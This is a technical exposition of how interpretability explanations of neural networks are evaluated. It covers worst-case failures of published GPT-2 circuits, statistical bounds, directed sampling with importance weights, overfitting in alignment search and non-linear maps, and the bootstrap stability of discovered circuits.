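An explanation with an IIA of 99.99% can still be wrong every time on one kind of input. The overall failure rate is a weighted average:

**overall failure rate = group's share × failure rate in the group + the rest's share × failure rate in the rest.**

If an explanation fails on all of a group that makes up 1 in 10,000 inputs, its average score drops by only 0.01 percentage points. But the explanation would be useless to someone whose prompts all belong to that group.

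If a fault appears in one of every 10,000 random tests, the chance that 1,000 independent tests all miss it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A researcher needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A single failure doesn't show what the failing inputs have in common, and a 95% chance of seeing at least five failures takes about 91,500 tests. A researcher who already suspects a particular group of inputs can find the fault by testing one input from that group.

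Rare groups matter more if a process such as training selects for them. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a reward model, a network that scores another network's behaviour during training. If researchers edit the reward model based on a circuit, training may push the other network towards exactly the cases where the edit fails. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

### The worst inputs for three published circuits

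In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined the worst cases of the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstring. They tested each circuit on a million pairs, combining every one of 1,000 clean inputs (the bases) with every one of 1,000 corrupted inputs (the sources for resample ablation).

For each pair they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's probabilities for the next token, M(t), and the circuit's, C(t):

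**KL = Σ M(t) · ln( M(t) / C(t) ),**

where the sum runs over all tokens t. The divergence is 0 if the two agree exactly, and it has no upper limit. If the model is certain of one token, the formula reduces to −ln C(t) for that token. A divergence of 0.69 then means that the circuit gives the token a probability of 50%, and 5.15 means about 0.6%.

The original datasets paired the inputs more restrictively. In IOI, for example, the clean and corrupted inputs had the same place and object and differed only in the names. The main experiment allowed any combination, and an appendix repeats it with a million pairs matched in the original way:

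| Circuit | Pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The IOI circuit's average is already bad with free pairing, so the original pairing is a better example of a fault that an average conceals. Its mean divergence is only 0.59, but its maximum is 15 times as large. One pair in 10,000 has a divergence above 5.34, and a researcher who tested 1,000 independent pairs would miss all of these about 90% of the time.

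The argument for free pairing is that the published explanation of IOI doesn't mention the place or the object. According to that explanation, some attention heads detect the repeated name and others copy the remaining one, so changing the object outside the circuit should make no difference. Free pairing is a fair test of the explanation, but it is harder than the test used to find the circuit, and scores from the two tests measure different things.

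### Patterns among the failures

In the worst IOI pair, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives someone a basketball. GPT-2 predicts "Tiffany" as the next word, while the circuit predicts "them". Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic.

The list of ten is weak evidence for this. It contains only six different clean inputs. One prompt about a kiss appears four times, and three of the six inputs are about basketballs. Another pattern fits the list even better, since in all ten pairs the right answer is a woman's name and the names in the corrupted input are men's.

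The appendix helps to separate the two. Seven of the ten different clean inputs in its list for the original pairing involve a kiss or a necklace. The dataset has eight objects, all equally common, so chance would produce seven or more about 0.35% of the time. The pattern in the names disappears, since only three of the ten right answers are women's names. The highest divergence on this list is 7.07, below the reported maximum of 8.83, so the list may come from a different run. Across all the freely paired results, divergences are also especially high for kisses and necklaces, though they are high for some other objects too.

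The kind of mistake changes with the pairing. In all ten listed cases with the original pairing, the circuit repeats the giver's name. For example, it predicts that Jacob gives a necklace to Jacob, where GPT-2 correctly predicts Stephen.

On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicts "file", although the clean input has no such parameter. Something outside the circuit evidently carries the name to the output. But each corrupted input appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so one unusual input can account for most of the ten worst. The researchers could not confirm any general rule for the docstring failures.

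The greater-than circuit is sounder. Its worst pairs combine a late year in the clean input, such as 1694, with a corrupted input ending in 01. Only five endings (95 to 99) are valid after 1694, while 98 (02 to 99) are valid after 1601. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five and the circuit did so over the 98, the divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3. Late years are therefore bound to give high divergences. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the model have the same most likely answer.

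### What a percentile can bound

The largest value in a sample shows only that the true maximum is at least that high. But a sample can give an upper limit for a percentile, such as the 99th, which is the value that 99% of all pairs stay at or below. The sample's own 99th percentile may be too low by chance, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add a safety margin ε and use a slightly higher percentile of the sample.

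Bounding the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.005 takes 1,049 independent samples. With the divergences sorted from smallest to largest, the bound is the value at position 0.995 × 1,049, rounded up to 1,044, which is the sixth-largest. This bound is too low only if at most five samples lie above the true 99th percentile. On average, about ten samples do, and the probability of five or fewer is just under 5%.

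A larger margin needs fewer samples. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule, the largest of 59 sampled values bounds the 95th percentile at the same confidence, and the largest of 299 bounds the 99th. With 750 more samples, the researcher can bound the 99th percentile with the sixth-largest value instead, which is usually a tighter limit.

The calculation works for any distribution of divergences. The main experiment has 93% confidence for the same percentile and margin if the crossed pairs are counted as 1,000 independent samples.

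A test that bounds the 99th percentile of error can completely miss a fault on 1 input in 10,000, because the bound doesn't limit how large the errors in the top 1% can be.

### When an extreme score is a false alarm

A bad score on one input doesn't always mean that the circuit failed there. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, study a common score that divides the circuit's effect by the model's effect. The effect is how far a preference, say for singular over plural verbs, shifts when the prompt changes. The score is

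**unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|.**

If the model's preference shifts by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, although the shifts differ by only 0.2. If the model's preference shifts by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.4, the unfaithfulness is only 0.5, although the difference is twice as large.

In GPT-2, one prompt reached an unfaithfulness of about 20, while most others from the same template scored well. Such extreme values usually came with a model effect close to zero, so a list of the worst cases by this score would mostly contain prompts on which the model itself hardly reacted.

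The KL divergence doesn't divide by the model's effect, so this objection doesn't account for the IOI failures. But the KL divergence can be large even when both networks prefer the same answer, as on the greater-than task. With either measure, a researcher should read the outputs before calling a high score a failure.

The same study also gives a reason to expect real failures to come in groups. For subject–verb agreement, the prompt templates fell into two sets, and the circuits that GPT-2 used for one set shared almost no connections with those for the other. A circuit chosen by its average importance over many templates could therefore work well on a common template and badly on a rare one. In one case, the researchers used a circuit found on another prompt to copy over activations that should have made a plural verb more likely, but the model favoured a singular verb.

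### The model's own mistakes as a group

Inputs that the model itself gets wrong are one group that is easy to identify in advance. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce these mistakes. GPT-2 chose the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts.

With everything outside the published IOI circuit held at its average value, the circuit restored 95.6% of GPT-2's mean preference for the right name. It agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly, but it reproduced only 15.2% of GPT-2's mistakes. Because mistakes are rare, overall agreement is still about 98.8%. Assuming that GPT-2 always picks the right name, without explaining how, would give slightly higher agreement, at 99.1%.

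Part of the gap may arise simply because a model's mistakes are often close calls, which a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with correct answers that were equally close, the gap shrank on several other tasks, but some of it remained for every IOI circuit. The result also depends on the replacement values. With resample ablation, the published circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes, but its agreement on correct answers fell to about 91%.

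They then looked for what the circuit had left out. Adding 63 attention-head outputs, each at a particular position in the sentence, raised the share of reproduced mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% on a separate set of 26,000 prompts. Random additions of the same structure reached at most 41.3%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes but matched 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts. Overall agreement therefore rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the average showed almost no improvement.

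The added heads also clarify the role of the object. When the researchers gave these heads information from a version of the prompt with "snack" in place of the original object, and changed nothing else, the answer returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. On these prompts the model is wrong and the original circuit is right, the reverse of the failures with kisses and necklaces. But in both studies, the object affects GPT-2's choice through parts of the network outside the published circuit. Neither study established which property of the object matters.

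Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for the model's correct and incorrect answers. This would also help with any other group a researcher can name, such as each object or template, if the group has enough tests.

An average can also mislead a researcher who only wants to choose the better of two circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size made by editing known ones. It reports that faithfulness scores sometimes rank a circuit above another that behaves substantially better on new inputs. This happened with resampled, average and zero replacement values.

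### Directing the search towards failures

Despite its title, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* draws its inputs at random and then inspects those with the worst results. A directed search instead chooses what to test next based on a guess about where failures are, or on the failures found so far. It can find a rare fault much sooner than random sampling, but the plain average of its results does not estimate the IIA, because it runs a larger share of hard tests than random sampling would.

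Asiaee corrects this with *importance weighting*. Let P(I) be the probability of intervention I under the distribution that the claim is about, and r(I) its probability under the researcher's guess. The researcher draws each test from a mixture of the two,

**q(I) = (1 − α) · P(I) + α · r(I),**

and multiplies its result by the weight **P(I)/q(I)**. If a test is a thousand times more likely under q than under P, it counts for a thousandth as much.

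Suppose a suspected group has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under P, and the researcher spends 30% of the draws on it, so α = 0.3:

| Tests | Probability under P | Probability under q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected group | 0.0001 | 0.30007 | 0.00033 |
| Everything else | 0.9999 | 0.69993 | 1.43 |

About 300 of every 1,000 tests now come from the group, whereas before, ten sets of 1,000 tests would have included about one. If the explanation always fails in the group and never elsewhere, the unweighted failure rate is about 30%. The weighted rate is 0.30007 × 0.00033 = 0.0001 on average, which is the true rate under P. The researcher can therefore report both the fault and an unbiased overall score from the same experiment.

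The researcher may use all earlier results to revise r after each test, as long as they choose it before drawing the next test. Because every draw has a 1 − α chance of coming from P, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), or 1.43 in the example. Without that limit, a single failure with a very low probability under r could receive an enormous weight and dominate the average.

The correction increases the number of tests needed to certify a good abstraction. In Asiaee's MNIST experiment, certifying an IIA of 90% took 131 tests with directed sampling and 64 with ordinary random sampling. One reason is that the betting method needs results between 0 and 1, so it divides the weighted results by 1.43. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% then means ruling out an average of 7% on the new scale. With a fixed bet of 0.5, this rescaling alone raises the number of passes needed from 62 to 88.

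Asiaee concludes that directed sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying a good score. The "failure-finding" test behind this asked how quickly each method could show that a poor abstraction, with an IIA of about 55%, scores below 70%. These are the median numbers of tests over five runs:

| Sampling method | Show that a poor score is below 70% | Certify a score of about 92% as at least 90% |
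|---|---|---|
| Random | 88 | 1,217 |
| Directed by a fixed guess | 201 | 1,708 |
| Directed by earlier failures | 118 | 3,800 |

The fixed guess favoured hidden units with large outgoing weights. Updating the guess from earlier failures beat the fixed guess in all five runs and random sampling in three. But random sampling had the lowest median, so the experiment doesn't show that updating has a clear advantage over it. A clear advantage was unlikely because the abstraction failed nearly half of all tests, so any method would soon have found failures. Directed search should help most when failures are rare and concentrated, which the experiment didn't test.

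The gain also depends on guessing the faulty group well. If r never draws from that group, only about 700 of the 1,000 tests come from P, and the chance of missing a fault on 1 input in 10,000 rises from 90% to 93%. The groups that Li and colleagues identify by running every swap within a sample could supply a guess, but only for groups common enough to appear in that sample. For rarer groups, a researcher needs another starting point, such as a feature that is irrelevant according to the explanation, like the object in IOI.

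### What it means to find no counterexample

If n independent random tests all pass, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. A directed search that finds no failures gives no such limit for the inputs it ignored, though it can give one for the group it searched if the researcher draws tests at random within that group. Finding no failures is more reassuring when the search was likely to find a failure if one existed.

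A researcher can estimate how often a directed search finds rare faults by planting faults in copies of the network and counting how many the search finds. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the network has a fault affecting 1 input in 10,000. After 1,000 random tests without a failure, that probability falls only to 47.5%, because the tests would probably miss such a fault. If the researcher instead runs a directed search that finds 80% of planted faults of this size, and it finds none in the real network, the probability falls from 50% to about 17%. The 17% figure is right only if natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, and they may be harder to find.

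A search of this kind covers only the inputs that the researcher makes available to it. The IOI dataset has eight objects, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso expect the circuit to do worse on others. Only a proof can rule out every failure, and Hadad and colleagues' certificates do so only within a stated region around known inputs.

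## Explanations fitted to the sample they are tested on

The sample sizes and confidence intervals given so far apply when the researcher fixed the explanation before drawing the tests. But researchers often use tests to find the explanation. They search for the directions along which swaps succeed, or for the connections that matter most on a set of prompts, and then report how well the resulting explanation scores. If the score comes from the tests that guided the search, or from very similar ones, it can be high even when the explanation fails on other inputs.

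### Learning where to swap

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find variables that are spread over many neurons. DAS learns a rotation of a layer's activations after which a few coordinates should carry the variable and the others should not. It has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a variable, and the number k of coordinates that the variable may occupy.
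2. A program draws pairs of a base b and a source s, and uses the high-level model to work out which output each swap should give.
3. For each pair, the program multiplies the layer's activations on both inputs by a rotation matrix R. It copies the first k coordinates from the rotated source to the rotated base, reverses the rotation, and runs the rest of the network.
4. It compares the network's output with the target and adjusts R slightly to make the target more likely.
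5. It repeats this for many pairs. The network's own weights never change.

If h(b) and h(s) are the layer's activations on the two inputs, the network continues from

**R⁻¹ [ first k coordinates of R·h(s), remaining coordinates of R·h(b) ].**

The network whose weights rotate its inputs by 20 degrees illustrates the search. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q, and it outputs true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Suppose we swap h₁ without any rotation, with (F, T) as the base and (T, T) as the source. The sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs false where the algorithm outputs true. Every swap succeeds if we first rotate the hidden state back by 20 degrees, or by any other angle from about 14 to 23 degrees, out of the 180 degrees that give different directions.

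Now suppose the sample contains only the inputs (T, T) and (F, F). Alignments across about 119 of the 180 degrees of rotation then pass every test, including the unrotated alignment that just failed. Held-out tests drawn from the same two inputs wouldn't expose the mistake.

On the shape-matching task, DAS found a rotation with an IIA of 100%, while the best score from a direct search over groups of neurons was 60%. The reported scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the training pairs, although Geiger and colleagues also created separate test pairs. This hardly matters for the small network, because splitting a 16-neuron layer into two halves of eight dimensions takes only 64 numbers to specify, and the search used 640,000 training pairs. With BERT, a perfect training score is weaker evidence, because a single 256-dimensional subspace takes 131,072 numbers to specify, and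 the search for the two-variable algorithm used 24,000 pairs.

### What held-out pairs share with training pairs

The usual precaution is to fit the rotation on some pairs and score it on others. How much this helps depends on how the held-out pairs differ from those used for fitting.

Suppose a researcher forms all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 sentences and holds out a random 10% of the pairs. Each sentence is in 1,999 pairs, so it still appears in about 1,800 training pairs. The held-out score shows that the rotation works for new combinations of sentences used in training.

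Holding out whole sentences is stricter, but held-out sentences built from a template still share names, objects and wording with the training sentences. If 10,000 sentences each use two of 100 names, each name appears in about 200 of them. After the researcher holds out a random 10% of the sentences, each name still appears in about 180 training sentences.

To test whether an alignment works for new names, the researcher has to split the names, not just the sentences, into training and test sets. This excludes a lot of data. If each sentence contains two names, and 80 names are for training and 20 for testing, about 64% of the sentences contain only training names and 4% contain only test names. The remaining 32% contain one of each, so they belong in neither set.

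The BERT experiment shows why new words might matter. DAS found a location that seemed to store whether one word entails the other, as "flowers" entails "plants". Geiger and colleagues then fitted a second rotation inside that location, and could swap the identity of a single word there with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that the location holds the two words, not the relation between them. An alignment fitted to such a location might have found directions that suit the particular words in the training pairs, and new sentences with the same words wouldn't reveal this. (In the shape-matching network, the same check scored only about 51%, so that location did seem to hold the relation itself.)

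### What happens if any map is allowed

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, which is a restrictive kind of map. Geiger and colleagues note that a non-linear map could suit a network whose variables lie on curved surfaces, if the map can be reversed. But a more flexible map can also compute part of the algorithm itself.

The first AND network is small enough to show this. Take an odd algorithm for AND with a variable V that is true when the two inputs differ. The output is true if the first input is true and V is false. This gives the right answer on all four inputs, though nothing in the network seems to check whether the inputs differ. Now let a map translate each hidden state into a value of V and a value of the first input:

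| Input | Hidden state (h₁, h₂) | V | First input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, T) | (0.50, 0.55) | 0 | 1 |
| (T, F) | (0.45, 0.05) | 1 | 1 |
| (F, T) | (0.05, 0.50) | 1 | 0 |
| (F, F) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we swap V, with (T, F) as the base and (F, F) as the source. The base translates to (1, 1). Replacing its V with the source's value, 0, gives (0, 1). This translates back to the hidden state (0.50, 0.55), and the network answers true, as the algorithm predicts. All four combinations of V and the first input appear in the table, so every swap produces an ordinary hidden state with the right answer, and all 16 tests pass.

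No linear map can achieve this. With a linear map, the sum h₁ + h₂ after a swap is one part from the source plus one part from the base. In the swap just described, the source (F, F) contributes nothing, so the base part for (T, F) must be above 1. The ordinary sum for (T, F) is only 0.50, so its source part must be below −0.5. If the base is instead (T, T) and the source is (F, T), linearity makes the sum after the swap equal to 1.05, the ordinary sum for (T, T), minus the source part for (T, F). That is above 1.55, so the network outputs true, but the algorithm outputs false because V is true in the source.

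The non-linear map succeeds because it works out for itself whether the inputs differ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something similar is possible in general. If a researcher may use any reversible map at each layer, then every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, for all the swaps that inputs can produce. The theorem has five assumptions:

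- The inputs can be numbered in a list, even an infinite one. This is true of text and of digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if it calculates with exact real numbers.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
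- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works through the network layer by layer. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute the variable's value from them and put it in one coordinate, with everything else stored in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map sends the new combination of coordinates to activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

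The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this map. Sutter and colleagues tried to align the shape-matching network with an algorithm that copies the first object and computes everything else in one step. Their non-linear map never scored above 55% when trained on 1.28 million swaps, even on those same swaps, but it scored over 99% on its training swaps when there were only 1,000 of them. The map could memorise a small sample but not a large one, so the 99% score is not evidence about how the network works.

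Another experiment used networks that the researchers had trained to follow a known algorithm. The task was to evaluate "(A and B) or (B and C)", where each of A, B and C is true if two vectors are equal. One algorithm stores the values of "A and B" and "B and C", while the other stores the values of B and "A or C". In networks trained to follow the first algorithm, linear maps at the second layer scored about 100% for that algorithm and 75% for the other. In networks trained to follow the second, the first scored about 65%. With non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in both sets of networks.

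### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues also tested maps on language models that had learned nothing. They used four sizes of Pythia model, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many stages of training. The task was IOI, and the proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. In "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", the order is ABBA and the answer is Anna. If the variable's value is replaced with ABAB from another sentence, the answer should change to Ben. The test only compares the two names, so guessing would score about 50%.

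The non-linear map was a small reversible neural network. Sutter and colleagues trained it on a million swaps at the middle layer, with half of the coordinates assigned to the variable. On models with random weights, it reached an IIA of 100% at all four sizes. The theorem doesn't predict this result, because these models can't do the task and so violate its last assumption.

The largest model began to solve the task at around step 3,000 of training, but the most flexible map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before training began. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end.

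These scores came from held-out sentences, but the same names could appear in both the training and test sets. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names, they could no longer find a working alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the fully trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100% on the new names, and the linear map scored reasonably high. In the main discussion, they say without qualification that the learned map fails to generalise to new names, but the appendix shows that this happened only in the untrained model.

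The map had probably learned how the random weights happen to encode each name. An untrained model still turns different sentences into different activations, so a sufficiently flexible map can learn which activations correspond to which name. It can't learn this for names missing from the data it was fitted to.

New test values don't always expose such a map. In the shape-matching task, every object is a random vector, so the test objects are all new, but a non-linear map still scored over 80% on untrained networks, where guessing would give 50%. A map that learns the general operation of comparing two vectors can apply it to vectors it was never trained on. The split by names exposed the map for the untrained language model because that map hadn't learned anything so general.

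### Restricting the maps

One reply is to allow only simple maps. Experiments on networks trained to use a known algorithm support this, since linear maps identified the right algorithm and non-linear ones didn't. The linear map's score also rose as the language model improved. Sutter and colleagues say these results incline them to favour linear maps here, but that they can't formally justify this preference.

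A linear search can miss a variable that the network uses. Some small recurrent networks that repeat sequences store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's length. A rotation can't separate identity from position. Geiger, Harding and Icard say in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that nobody has yet shown a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pre-trained large language model. But most searches have looked only for linear representations.

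Linear maps can also fit structure that training didn't create. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained networks on the shape-matching task. It achieved nothing in small networks, but its score rose when the hidden layer was many times larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took this as a sign that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. But the rise with width suggests that a wide enough random layer contains some directions that score well.

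Measuring a map's flexibility is therefore safer than assuming that linear maps are harmless. A researcher can do this by fitting the same kind of map, with the same amount of data, to an untrained copy of the network. This is a stricter baseline than the random rotation that Wu and colleagues used for Alpaca, because the search can exploit any structure in the untrained network. The non-linear map for IOI scored 100% on both the trained and the untrained 410-million-parameter model when names could overlap, so that score provided no evidence about what training had produced. When the names were separate, the two models' scores differed.

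Sutter and colleagues point to similar attempts in the older debate about probes, such as checking how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. None of these attempts settled how complex a probe should be. A failed search is also hard to interpret. For one of five separately trained copies of the largest Pythia model, the search found no good alignment even though the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the optimisation was the cause.

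### Demanding generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard instead reply that a network does implement an algorithm even if only a very complicated map reveals it, but that not every implementation gives a good explanation. They accept it as an implementation because the map gives real control. Someone who has the map can set the algorithm's variable and get the output that the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think that a good explanation should also predict behaviour that nobody has observed yet. Suppose a child is shown two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or neither does, as opposed to only one. If our explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we expect the child to succeed with arrows too. The child only has to recognise whether two arrows point the same way, and the rest of the algorithm stays the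 same. If the child fails, the explanation was too general. Likewise, an alignment should still work for inputs outside the set used to find it, and ideally help predict what the network will do after further training. They think this is more likely if the map follows the network's own way of representing things, which would be one reason to prefer linear maps where they work.

They also describe the maps in the theorem as strikingly difficult to find, even with multi-layer reversible networks. This matches the result for the algorithm that copies the first object, but not the IOI experiment, where training such a network produced a perfect map for models that couldn't do the task. The difficulty of finding a map therefore does little to stop a wrong explanation from passing the test.

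The distinction between implementation and explanation clarifies the case of the untrained language model. A researcher who only wants to control the model's answers for familiar names can use the map. But the map fails when the names change, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the model has a mechanism for the order of names.

The failure on new names is a sampling problem. The claim was about all names but was tested on only some, and a more varied sample would have lowered the score. The odd algorithm for AND, however, passes on all four possible inputs and all 16 swaps. More data therefore can't help a researcher choose between two alignments that both pass every possible test. To reject one, the researcher has to restrict the maps or make a claim that goes beyond those inputs, such as one about how the network will change with more training.

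### Circuits found on a different sample

A circuit search also fits its result to a sample. A program typically scores each connection by swapping in its value from a corrupted input, averages the scores over the sample, and keeps the connections with the highest averages. Méloux and colleagues treat the resulting circuit as a statistical estimate and ask how much it changes when the sample changes.

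The prompts are redrawn 100 times with the bootstrap, which samples with replacement, and the whole search is repeated each time. For example, five prompts A, B, C, D and E might become A, A, C, D and D. A large redrawn dataset lacks about 37% of the original prompts.

They measure overlap with the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Identical circuits score 1, and circuits with no shared connections score 0.

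The models were the smallest GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject–verb agreement. The table gives averages over all of these, and compares the bootstrap with fresh datasets from the same generator and with paraphrased prompts:

| Change to the data | Mean overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model differ |
|---|---|---|
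| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

The gap between the first two rows is puzzling because, for a simple average, bootstrap samples vary about as much as fresh samples of the same size. The two conditions may differ in something else, such as dataset size, or the search may work poorly when prompts are repeated. The last row isn't fully comparable either, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Still, 0.790 seems the better guide to what another researcher with new data would find.

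### Why small changes in the scores matter

Part of the instability comes from differences between inputs. In GPT-2, even exact scores for a connection had a standard deviation across inputs of about half their mean. The average over a large dataset can still be reliable. With 1,000 independent inputs, its standard error would be 0.5/√1000, or about 1.6%, of the mean.

When two connections have nearly equal scores and only one can stay in the circuit, the choice between them can depend on which inputs were sampled. Suppose their true average scores are 1.00 and 1.02, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across inputs. If their errors are independent, a sample of 100 inputs puts them in the wrong order about 39% of the time. With 10,000 inputs, this falls to about 0.2%. More data can therefore remove this instability, unless the two connections are exactly tied.

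More data wouldn't remove the differences between inputs. If a connection matters a lot for some prompts and little for others, a precise estimate of its average effect can still describe few of those prompts well.

More data would not remove the effect of the corruption either. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupted inputs by adding random noise to the vectors representing the tokens, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength, and their overlap varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of around 0.2. Weak corruption tests which connections carry a small disturbance, while strong corruption tests which connections matter when most of the input's information is gone. There is no reason to expect both to produce the same circuit, so a researcher has to state which strength the claim applies to or show that the circuit holds across a range of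 strengths.

### Different circuits that do equally well

Circuits also depended on the method of scoring. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search for the greater-than task on the instruction-tuned Llama model. They compared each result with the "median" circuit, which had 28 connections. The number of shared connections follows from the sizes and the Jaccard index:

| Version of the search | Connections | Shared with the median circuit | Jaccard index | Inputs on which circuit and model differ |
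|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients averaged between inputs, mean replacement (median circuit) | 28 | 28 | 1.000 | 19% |
| Same gradients, corrupted replacement | 16 | 16 | 0.571 | 20% |
| Same, but with the median score instead of the sum | 10 | 3 | 0.086 | 20% |
| Gradients averaged between activations | 17 | 4 | 0.098 | 20% |
| Gradient at one point | 23 | 15 | 0.417 | 20% |
| Gradients at two points | 16 | 13 | 0.419 | 20% |
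| Mean replacement for each position | 33 | 14 | 0.298 | 41% |

Six of the seven circuits match the model about equally often, although one of them shares only three connections with the median circuit. A network can contain several routes to the same answer, so more than one of these circuits may be adequate. But circuits with the same error rate can make errors on different inputs, so two that each differ from the model on 20% of inputs could differ from each other on up to 40%. A researcher would have to compare the circuits input by input before calling them interchangeable.

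The second row also shows a weakness of the Jaccard index. The median circuit contains all 16 of that circuit's connections, so the two differ only in how many connections they include. An index of 0.571 makes the difference look serious.

On the other two tasks, the outputs of the same model's circuits differed from the model's own on 69% to 82% of inputs. The IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 connections. These circuits explain little whether or not they are stable, and their variation is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour well.

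If several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data, no sample can single out one of them, and a search may switch between them. Méloux and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but noisy estimates would also produce varying circuits.

### Is an overlap of 0.8 a good requirement?

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean overlap above 0.8 between bootstrap circuits as a minimum. This threshold is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If two circuits have ten connections each and differ in one, their overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. If they differ in two, it falls to 0.67. For circuits with three connections, a single difference lowers the overlap to 0.5, while circuits with 100 connections can differ in 11 and still exceed 0.8.

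The mean overlap can also be high when the search has found two different circuits. Suppose half the bootstrap samples give one circuit and half give another, with an overlap of 0.62 between them. About half of all comparisons are then between identical circuits, so the mean is about 0.81 and the result passes. This is worth checking because the overlaps for GPT-2 sometimes formed several separate clusters.

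A search that always returned the whole network would score a perfect 1, so passing doesn't show that a circuit is right. A correct circuit can also fail if the network has several that work. The requirement is more useful as a warning that some details of a diagram made from one dataset may be due to that dataset.

The evidence comes almost entirely from one family of methods, which estimate each connection's importance from gradients. Méloux and colleagues argue that other methods have the same problem because they also average variable scores and then choose which connections to keep. That is plausible, but the amount of instability depends on the noise in the scores and the rule for choosing connections.

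They also note that their measure counts all connections equally, so a circuit's core could be stable even if its peripheral connections vary between resamples. A researcher could check this by counting how many of the 100 resampled circuits contain each connection. A connection that appears in 98 of them is a much safer part of the explanation than one that appears in 51. To see whether the core also reproduces the model's behaviour, the researcher would need to test it on prompts that were not used in the search.
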